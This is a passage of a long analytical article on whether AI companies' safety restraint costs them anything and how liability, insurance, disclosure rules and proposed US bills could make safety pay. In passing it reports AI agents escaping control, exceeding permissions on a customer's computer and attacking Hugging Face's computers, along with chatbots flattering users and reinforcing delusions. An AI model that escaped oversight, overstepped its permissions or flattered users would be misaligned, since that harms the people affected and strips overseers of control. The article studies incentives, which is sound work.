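| The same 60 to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Pretraining is only one source of progress. While pretraining is delayed, the company can keep improving its methods and existing models, and the delayed model will benefit from those improvements once its training begins. The waiting period has more effect because it interrupts the loop in which each model helps build the next. Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, and all the estimates are uncertain. The group wants a much longer slowdown, so it has no reason to make Anthropic look good. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment.

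Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post that doubts Anthropic's motives, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day when training starts. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. That makes the delay more credible, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but it also means the delay wasn't new when Amodei announced it. Anthropic's products had meanwhile arrived on schedule, including two new models released ten days before the company went public.

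According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, this delay was longer than the pretraining delay and set Anthropic back more, while its rivals went on releasing models. The size of the lead is Amodei's own estimate.

The commercial pressure was clearer in a smaller case from February 2025. Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed, though nobody could have known how long that would be. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that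 after nearly a week the testers concluded the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision painful.

### The Pentagon and the safety framework

Anthropic's most expensive refusal was to the US Defense Department, which gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Early in 2026 the department asked for the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to most military uses, such as intelligence analysis and planning, but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei argued that today's models aren't reliable enough for such weapons.

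On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of that week to agree. Amodei publicly refused. When the deadline passed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth said he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a measure meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. The label became official in March. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline. It said its contract ruled out the same two uses, but critics found the wording loose, and OpenAI amended the contract a few days later.

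The lost contract was a small part of the cost. Anthropic's sales in February were running at about $14 billion a year, so even the full $200 million would have been under 2% of a year's revenue. The label was a much bigger threat because it could frighten off any company that also worked for the military. Anthropic sued, and one of its executives told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, though this estimate came from a litigant that needed to show harm. In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order, and the litigation continued into August.

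By all three conditions, this is the strongest case of restraint in the AI industry so far. Anthropic gave up a known contract while the government was pushing it to drop its limits, and it kept them even after a rival had signed. Claude did become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, but that was poor compensation for a government ban, and Anthropic could not have counted on it.

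On the same day that Hegseth set his deadline, Anthropic published a looser version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the earlier versions, the company would stop training more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic now promises a delay only if it believes it leads the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant. The new version presents most of the stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that it made no sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". But the new policy also requires the company to publish regular risk reports and let outsiders review some of them.

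Anthropic kept a limit that its rival's new contract had made more expensive, but it dropped a promise because of what rivals were doing. No public evidence links the two decisions.

Kaplan argues that stopping alone does little good when others carry on. But that also applies to refusing the Pentagon, which could buy its models elsewhere and did, so it can't explain why Anthropic treated the two cases differently. A company may feel more responsible for what a customer does with its model than for the pace of an industry. Anthropic could also estimate the cost of refusing two uses, which was the loss of one customer. The cost of a promise to stop training has no upper limit, because each month of waiting puts the company further behind and makes it harder to raise money for the next model.

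Anthropic continued to hold models back after it loosened its policy. It withheld Mythos for months and later delayed pretraining, although neither decision necessarily followed from the policy. Without the earlier promise, however, outsiders could no longer say in advance what Anthropic would do, or complain if it did something else.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google kept a similar limit for nearly seven years. In 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In June it published AI principles that listed things it would not build, including AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. It said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

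That October, Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked the government certifications for part of it. Google might therefore have lost the contract anyway, which makes the cost of the pledge hard to calculate. Amazon and Microsoft kept bidding, and Palantir took over much of the work on Maven.

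Google weakened its pledge before dropping it. In 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion across four companies. In February 2025 it deleted the list of things it wouldn't build. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but doesn't rule out any product. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change in a blog post, writing that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Five months later, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each received a Pentagon AI contract worth up to $200 million.

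The contract came after Google changed its principles, which doesn't prove that Google changed them to win it. Hassabis and Manyika may believe what they wrote. But their argument also applied in 2018, when the United States and China were already competing over AI, and Google adopted the pledge anyway. By the time Google revised its principles, the military had become a much larger buyer of AI and the company's staff had less power to object. In 2024, Google fired about 50 people after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

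Google gave up Maven because skilled employees were angry and could easily find other jobs. If the risk of losing them outweighed the revenue lost to the pledge, the pledge made commercial sense in 2018 and stopped doing so when that risk faded.

### The robot makers' letter

In October 2022 six robotics companies published an open letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to look for technical features that would make their robots harder to arm. They said they had no objection to the weapons governments already used to defend themselves.

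The letter cost its signatories little at the time, because none of them relied on selling armed robots. It also set them apart from Ghost Robotics, which sold four-legged robots to the American military and hadn't signed. A year earlier, a rifle maker had shown a gun mounted on a Ghost Robotics machine.

Robot dogs that appeared to be Unitree's soon carried weapons anyway. In 2023 US Marines test-fired a rocket launcher from one. In 2024 an American company, Throwflame, began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower on its back, apparently built on a Unitree machine. That same year, Chinese state television showed soldiers exercising in Cambodia with a rifle-carrying robot that observers identified as Unitree's. Unitree has said it doesn't sell to the Chinese military.

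This may all be consistent with the letter. Unitree sold its smaller robot dogs to the public for a few thousand dollars, and nobody has shown that it helped with the weapons. The other signatories sold fewer, more expensive machines, which made it easier to know their customers. Boston Dynamics could also threaten to withdraw a customer's licence and warranty, as it did in 2021 when an art collective put a paintball gun on one of its robots.

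To keep the spirit of the promise, Unitree would have had to check its buyers, and each check would have slowed the cheap, open sales its business depended on. The words "when possible" let Unitree decide how much checking to do. A promise about a company's own conduct can be cheap and easy to keep if its customers cause the harm.

### Promises with an exit

Some AI safety frameworks let a company lower its safeguards if a rival does. Anthropic said in a footnote to its October 2024 policy that it might do this if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own models would then add little to the risk. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Before using it, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It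 must also keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's.

The reasoning holds for some dangers and fails for others. If a rival's chatbot already gives anyone instructions for a weapon, a second chatbot that does the same helps almost nobody new. But if two companies each run an independent 10% risk of losing control of their own systems, the chance of at least one disaster is 19%. The second company adds nine percentage points to the first's 10%, so it can't excuse its risk by pointing to the first.

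These clauses also change how firms react to one another. A company that promises to slow down if its rivals do can help start a slowdown, but one that promises to relax its safeguards if its rivals do lets the least careful firm set the standard. If every framework has the second kind of clause, one firm that relaxes its safeguards can lead all the others to do the same. OpenAI's conditions guard against this to some extent, but the company itself decides whether they are met.

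Legal duties are harder to revise than voluntary promises. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California's SB 53 and kept its own framework. A company may prefer two documents so that it can be more ambitious in the voluntary one without creating a legal liability. It can also change the voluntary one whenever it likes. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to admit outside evaluators but haven't given them the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

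### Scoring the commitments

Two groups of researchers have tried to measure whether companies keep such promises. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments they had made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. They used a detailed marking scheme for each commitment and based the scores on what companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

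A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may guard its model weights well and say nothing, because describing its security helps attackers. OpenAI's top score shows that it publishes more than others, but the eight commitments didn't include, for example, the computing power it promised its Superalignment team.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. Twelve of the 20 had published one by that spring, though xAI's was only a draft, which the company failed to finish by its own deadline. The 2025 evaluation that praised xAI's wording on whistleblowers scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework combining the best practices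 from all twelve would have scored 52%. Few companies had said how much risk they would accept or exactly what result would make them stop.

These scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries that have spent decades learning from accidents. The scores also measure what the frameworks say, not how well companies follow them. Still, the gaps the researchers found are where a precise promise would restrict companies most. A company that names the test result at which it will stop can't easily change its mind if that result arrives while it is competing with rivals. Most of the companies did publish a framework, which requires little sacrifice.

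### Other reasons to hold back

Restraint that passes the test may still have a commercial motive. Companies might hold back because they fear liability, because caution is good publicity, or because they are far enough ahead of competitors to risk a delay.

Fear of liability fits OpenAI's pauses best, since both followed incidents in which its agents had escaped. It fits the GPT-6.1 Astra case fairly well, because an agent that exceeds its permissions on a customer's computer would cause damage that is easy to trace. It explains Anthropic's pretraining delay less well, because there was no incident or victim. It can't explain Anthropic's Pentagon refusal, which created legal trouble for the company.

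Publicity is a more serious explanation for Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then White House AI adviser, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) calls this a convenient line for Anthropic's opponents and judges that the company's leaders mean what they say. The market's reaction is ambiguous. According to WPXI, Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay. But Tech Trenches notes that MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it. At the least, investors didn't treat the six-week delay as a serious loss.

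Anthropic's delays look more like decisions it later found useful to mention than like advertisements, since a company that wanted only publicity would have announced them at once. Anthropic disclosed the pretraining delay among the risks in its prospectus a month before Amodei presented it as an example to others, and he described what the Mythos delay had cost only months after it ended. The delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet became public about three months afterward, in a magazine interview. Still, a company can also benefit from a reputation for quiet virtue.

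The third explanation has the most support, partly because Anthropic has written it into its new policy, which promises a delay only if the company leads. Anthropic also held Mythos back when, by Amodei's account, it was several months ahead. Google could easily afford to lose the cloud contract in 2018, which was worth at most $1 billion a year, when its parent company had revenue of about $137 billion. The explanation is also consistent with the studies of airlines and factories, in which firms short of money had more accidents.

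GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't fit this explanation easily. OpenAI shelved it just after Anthropic released a new model, when OpenAI had no comfortable lead. But OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, and it had a replacement ready seven weeks later. The Pentagon dispute doesn't fit easily either, because Anthropic's lead over other labs didn't protect it from the government.

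## Whether unsafe products cost their makers

Safety pays only if an unsafe product costs its maker enough, whether because investors sell its shares, customers leave or courts order it to pay.

### Investors after a recall

An event study compares a company's share price in the days around an announcement with the price expected from the whole market's movement. The difference is investors' estimate of how much the news will cost the company.

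*Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2013) applied this method to 816 recalls of cars, food, drugs, medical devices and consumer goods between 2006 and 2010. Over the 11 days around the announcement, the recalling firm lost an average of 1.72% of its value, or about $286 million. Earlier research on cars and drugs, cited in the paper, found that shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of the recall. Investors apparently expect lawsuits and lost goodwill on top of that cost.

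These losses give a firm a reason to avoid faults, but not necessarily to act quickly once it finds one. Yubo Chen, Shankar Ganesan and Yong Liu studied US consumer product recalls from 1996 to 2007, and reported in the Journal of Marketing in 2009 that firms that recalled proactively lost more value than firms that responded passively. They suggest that investors take a prompt recall as a sign that the company expects heavy losses. A manager who holds shares and has just learned of a fault therefore has a reason to wait. Waiting may still cost the firm more in the end, because more people may get hurt, but an event study covers only a few days and does not measure those later losses.

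Rivals don't seem to gain much from a recall. Kini and colleagues found that rivals' shares also fell slightly, and fell more when the recalling firm's shares fell more. Investors may expect stricter rules for the whole industry or less trust in the type of product. Shares in the recalling firm's main suppliers fell 1.23%. Some of the cost of a careless decision therefore falls on companies that had no part in it.

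### AI incidents and share prices

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value, with larger losses at small firms and after more recent failures. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found a much larger average loss, 21.04%, at five US financial companies. That average is a poor guide to losses at other firms, because one company in trouble for other reasons could account for much of it.

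The best-known loss had little to do with safety. In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer in a promotional video. The mistake hurt nobody, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value. The shares recovered within about three months. *RealHarm* (2025), a review of publicly reported failures of language model applications, found only two cases in which the main damage to the company was financial, and Bard was the larger. According to *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), the fall in share price coincided with growing criticism of Google's technical readiness in AI. Investors who feared that Google was falling behind gave it a reason to hurry.

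A small fall in the share price is harder to interpret. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed that type of risk. Investors may already have lowered their valuation of the company to account for the risk, or they may expect the incident to cost the company nothing.

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, looked for a longer-term effect. Shen used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 to measure daily news about four kinds of AI risk: misinformation, privacy and security, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Shen then tested whether shares that moved with each kind of news earned different returns. Only misinformation had a reliable effect. Buying the shares most exposed to it and selling the least exposed earned about 0.5% a month after adjusting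 for other risks. But the misinformation measure peaked on news about regulation, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, so Shen thinks investors were responding to how clear AI policy was.

A company's shares can fall when it causes an accident, even if investors didn't demand a higher return for that risk beforehand. Theory predicts that they won't demand one, because they can protect themselves against an accident at one company by owning shares in many.

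### Whether customers leave

Kini and colleagues found that firms' sales fell compared with those of similar firms in the one to two years after a recall, and that the recalling firms spent more on advertising. They also found that firms with larger market shares had more recalls, which fits the theory that a firm lets quality slip when its customers have few alternatives.

Popular AI products have kept growing after scandals. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made it flatter them, and 800 million by that October, according to the company. Grok's downloads rose after people began using it to undress strangers in photographs. Tesla delivered nearly five times as many cars in 2023 as in 2019, although US regulators opened an investigation into Autopilot crashes in 2021. These products might have grown faster without the bad publicity.

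Business buyers have more reason to care about safety, because they often pay when a product fails. Reuters' *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025) describes a survey of 975 executives by the accounting firm EY. Nearly every large company that had introduced AI had lost some money at first, often because of flawed output, bias or breaches of rules. Fewer reported legal trouble or damage to their reputation.

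A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a passenger about $482 after the airline's chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about a refund. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If courts hold businesses responsible for the chatbots they use, those businesses have a reason to choose reliable suppliers.

Business buyers mostly react to harm to themselves. Samsung banned its staff from using ChatGPT in 2023 after engineers pasted confidential source code into it. In a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, only 11% of companies had changed their AI model supplier in the past year, and better performance was the main reason for choosing a new model. The surge in Claude downloads after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms is a partial exception, because those users were reacting to possible harm to other people.

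### The Tesla verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report based on the news site Electrek, reports these figures.

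The $243 million total is about 0.25% of Tesla's 2025 revenue of $95 billion, or slightly less than one day's sales. It is also nearly six times the jury's estimate of Tesla's share of the harm. An award that large can be reasonable if most victims never win a case. If one victim in six won an award of this size, Tesla would pay, on average, for roughly its share of the harm.

Tesla has appealed, arguing in November 2026 that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would cut the total to about $172 million, which would cover Tesla's share of the harm only if at least one victim in four won. Business groups led by the US Chamber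 of Commerce say the award could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that such awards encourage companies to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta's August 2026 settlement covers the design of Facebook and Instagram, not its chatbots, although the states had also alleged that Meta used children's data to train AI models (Insider.gr's *Meta*). It resolves claims by 48 states and Washington, D.C., and still needed a judge's approval when the parties announced it. *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (Ashalem de Andres and Alacaci, 2026) reports that about $12.7 billion goes to the states and that the other $5.3 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar measures and payments.

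Meta will pay its $18 billion settlement with US states over ten years, and its 2025 revenue was $201 billion, according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*. The payments therefore average about 0.9% of that revenue a year. Meta's shares closed about 1% higher on the day of the settlement. Investors may have been relieved, since Meta had estimated that losing could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Politis' *Συμβιβασμός-μαμούθ της Meta*.

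The product changes in Meta's settlement may cost it more than the payments, because it earns money from the time people spend on its platforms. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for under-18s, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and an independent auditor who can report to the states. The daily limit drops to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps, so the states accepted that a company loses more by restricting its product when its rivals don't do the same.

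New Mexico went to trial instead and won $567 million, or roughly $270 per resident. The settlement gives the other states at most about $57 per resident over ten years. The New Mexico award may fall on appeal, and the cases weren't identical, but the comparison suggests that settling saved the company money.

Florida also stayed out, and its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the payouts "peanuts" compared with the harm. A month earlier he had asked the appeals court to overturn the Tesla verdict, arguing in part that excessive punitive damages hold back useful innovation. How much a company pays can depend on which cases state officials decide to pursue.

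### The suits against OpenAI and the chatbot settlements

Uthmeier also filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI, in June 2026, naming both the company and Sam Altman. Eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts. According to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, they allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that the chatbot reinforced delusions and coached people to harm themselves. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) reports that prosecutors described a reckless pursuit of profit. These allegations have not been proved in court. OpenAI says it has introduced protections for different age groups and will keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*.

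The states also want OpenAI to give up the profits it made from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). That could be a small sum, since a teenager with a $20-a-month subscription brings in $240 a year before costs. Civil penalties could be much larger. A payment the size of New Mexico's award against Meta would be more than 4% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion.

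Character.AI and Google settled with the families who had sued them but did not publish the terms, so outsiders cannot compare the settlement amounts with the companies' revenue. The secrecy also makes it harder for other chatbot makers to learn what a similar death would cost them.

| Case | Amount | Share of yearly revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, fatal Autopilot crash | $243 million | About 0.25% | On appeal |
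| Meta, 48 states | Up to $18 billion over ten years | About 0.9% a year | Needed court approval in August 2026 |
| Meta, New Mexico | $567 million | About 0.3% | Meta said it would appeal |
| Air Canada, chatbot refund | About $482 | Close to zero | Decided |
| OpenAI, nine states | None yet | Unknown | Allegations only |
| Character.AI and Google, families | Not published | Unknown | Settled |

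### Which harms have a price

Benavides Leon wasn't a Tesla customer, so her case shows that a company can have to pay for harm to an outsider. Her family could sue because they knew which car had hit her and who had made it. Facebook also agreed to pay $650 million, less than 1% of its 2020 revenue, in a settlement over its face recognition feature. Users didn't have to prove an injury because an Illinois law lets people claim a fixed sum when a company collects their biometric data without consent. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Meta shut the feature down eight months after a court approved the settlement.

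Copyright claims have cost an AI company much more relative to its revenue. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Its annualized revenue was then about $5 billion. No one had been injured, but the claimants held registered copyrights and the law set minimum damages for each work. A harm can therefore be expensive without being especially serious if the law makes it easy to identify the victims and calculate what they are owed.

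Diffuse harms may cost companies less because the victims are harder to identify. Allmendinger and colleagues compare two incidents involving Alphabet in November 2024. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings had disclosed the first type of risk but never the second. Legal immunity can also protect companies from these costs, even when the victims are easy to identify. People who lose money to deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook know they have been cheated, but US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

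Delay also makes damages cost a company less. The Tesla jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash, and the company was still appealing more than a year later. At an interest rate of 10%, a payment made seven and a half years after an accident costs a company about half as much as the same payment made immediately.

A company can't pay more in damages than it has, which weakens its incentive to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose the robot company is worth $100 million and a software fault could do $1 billion of harm across all its hospitals. A safeguard that cuts the chance of this by 2 percentage points prevents $20 million of expected harm but saves the company at most $2 million, even if the courts take everything it has. Large AI companies could pay far more, but damages can't fully deter a disaster on the scale of Covid-19. The International Monetary Fund estimated the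 output lost to the pandemic at $13.8 trillion, which is more than any company is worth. A court order can apply before the harm occurs, and the states suing OpenAI have asked for one that would bar it from developing self-improving AI models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

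## Ways to make safety pay

A company that looks only at profit adopts a safeguard when it costs less than the harm the company expects to pay for. Governments, insurers and owners can change that calculation by making harm more expensive, making it more likely that someone notices, or stopping rivals from profiting while a careful company waits.

### Liability and fines

In the two-firm race, haste was worth 26.2 to each firm, so a guaranteed penalty above 26.2 made both firms careful. Real penalties are uncertain. If a regulator catches only one hasty firm in five, the penalty has to exceed 131 to have the same effect. If a firm owes damages only after a disaster, they have to be larger still. The risk of disaster is 6% when one firm hurries and the other doesn't, so the hasty firm's damages would have to exceed 437, even if courts always blamed the right firm.

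Making the firm fully compensate outsiders, who lose 1,000 in that example, would be more than enough to deter it from hurrying if it could pay. But if the firm has only 100, it risks at most 6 in damages, on average, by hurrying and gains 26.2. Fines have the same weakness. If the firm has a one-in-five chance of getting caught, it expects to lose at most 20, whether the fine is 131 or 5,000. The regulator would have to catch more than 26% of firms that hurry, or make firms set money aside or buy insurance before they start.

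Workplace injuries are the best test of whether liability makes employers careful. In 1911, American states began requiring employers to pay injured workers regardless of fault. Around 1990, the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that without this system the workplace death rate would be at least a fifth higher. But the system has advantages that most AI cases lack, because the victim and the employer are known from the first day, the law sets the payment, and the money arrives within weeks.

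Some lawmakers want to make it easier to hold AI companies responsible. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would give AI firms a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Victims would no longer have to argue that the company owed them care, but they would still have to trace the harm to something it did. The draft would also override state AI laws, so it could remove some protections while adding others.

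### Insurance

Mandatory insurance can give firms a reason to prevent harm they are too small to pay for. The $100 million robot company could save at most $2 million from a safeguard that prevented $20 million of expected harm. If the law required it to carry $1 billion of cover, and the insurer based the premium on risk, the safeguard would cut the premium by about $20 million, giving the company the same reason as everyone else to adopt it.

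This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is there. If it can't, the premium stays the same either way, and the company has even less reason to be careful because the insurer pays for accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurers do enough to outweigh it. Insurers can make customers pay part of each loss, set premiums firm by firm, inspect, refuse cover, or refuse claims from customers who broke the terms. Some have also paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. Others have charged too little to win customers, settled for superficial compliance, or encouraged customers to hide information that could be used against them in court.

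The paper finds that the gains from insurance are smallest for small risks and accidents that hurt a firm's own customers, because the market already punishes those, and largest for catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Insurance could therefore be most useful where reputation gives firms the least incentive to be safe.

For frontier AI, the paper recommends a single specialised insurer that covers a few large developers against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally the developers would own it jointly. A sole insurer can demand safeguards because it doesn't have to compete with rivals on price. The law would have to make the cover compulsory and forbid developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in this market, but the company didn't fund the research.

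Nuclear power offers a precedent. Since 1957, US law has required reactor operators to carry private insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator has to contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion, so each has a financial stake in its competitors' safety. The same law caps the industry's liability, so the public would still bear part of the cost of a very large accident.

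Insurance for AI is available on a much smaller scale. Munich Re has sold cover against AI errors since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer a policy through the Lloyd's of London market for losses when a chatbot or other AI tool fails. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard policy wording to exclude claims over generative AI. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of its sources put the amount much lower. Even $300 million is only about a sixtieth of what Meta agreed to pay the states, so it would cover only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe.

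### Disclosure and inspection

Penalties can be smaller if more careless firms get caught, and disclosure laws try to catch more of them by making companies report on themselves. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new rules, lists four state laws. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028. Connecticut's law is narrower and covers internal channels for reporting risks and protection for whistleblowers.

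Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework broke a promise. Under California's law, the state can now fine it up to $1 million per violation. At its February 2026 rate of sales, Anthropic takes in that much in about 40 minutes. The EU's penalties are much larger. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue, which would be about $6 billion for a company of Meta's size.

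These laws are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce harm, but older industries offer three useful studies.

| Study | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Levine, Toffel and Johnson, in Science (2012) | California chose workplaces for safety inspections at random | 9.4% fewer injury claims and 26% lower injury costs than at similar workplaces that escaped inspection |
| Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, in the Journal of Accounting and Economics (2017) | Listed mine owners had to put their safety records in their financial reports | 13% fewer injuries and 11% fewer violations, with output per worker down about 0.9% |
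| Johnson, in the American Economic Review (2020) | The US workplace safety regulator issued press releases about large fines | 73% fewer violations at nearby workplaces in the same industry |

The inspection study is the strongest because random selection rules out inspectors having chosen places that were about to improve. It also found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales. The mining study is the most relevant to disclosure. Mine safety records were already on a government website, so the improvement came from bringing them to investors' attention. That improvement was slightly larger than the rise in injuries we would expect if the price of a mine's metal doubled.

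An AI company's report is harder to use than a mine's, because a mine can count injuries and compare itself with nearby mines, while a safety framework mostly describes what a company intends to do. A company can also comply by promising less. If it can be fined for breaking a precise promise but not for making a vague one, its lawyers will recommend the vague one. Independent audits like those Illinois has planned help only if the framework is specific enough for an auditor to find that the company broke it.

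A more direct approach is to set a legal minimum level of safety. In Tsoy's model, where firms build products on another company's AI, such a minimum raises investment in safety. A strict minimum also cuts profits, which could slow adoption or drive the AI supplier out of the market. In a related model by Laufer and colleagues, weak rules can backfire because one firm does less once the law makes another do more. Tsoy doesn't find this effect, and attributes the difference to how the two models treat competition and the cost of safety.

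### The bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. It would require developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside reviewers, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed would face civil or criminal penalties, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains.

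By December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* listed two more major proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | What the company would have to do | What haste could cost it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Accept audits, publish risk plans and report incidents | Suspension and penalties |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before it releases an advanced model | Any sales before approval |
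| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Admit government evaluators and keep to limits on capability growth, if the government sets them | Liability for its models' unintended actions against outsiders |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government has to find a danger before it can intervene. The MONITOR Act reverses this burden of proof, so a company that needs approval loses money every week it can't show that its model is safe. That gives it a strong reason to test early, but also a reason to lobby the people who grant approval. A slow or understaffed regulator would also hold up safe models along with dangerous ones.

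The SAFE AI Act is the closest match to the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's computers. It would let a company in Hugging Face's position sue the developer without having to prove that the developer had been careless. But most of the act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

The original FRONTIER Act would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but they will face a Republican president, which makes the timing and scope of any law uncertain,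 according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

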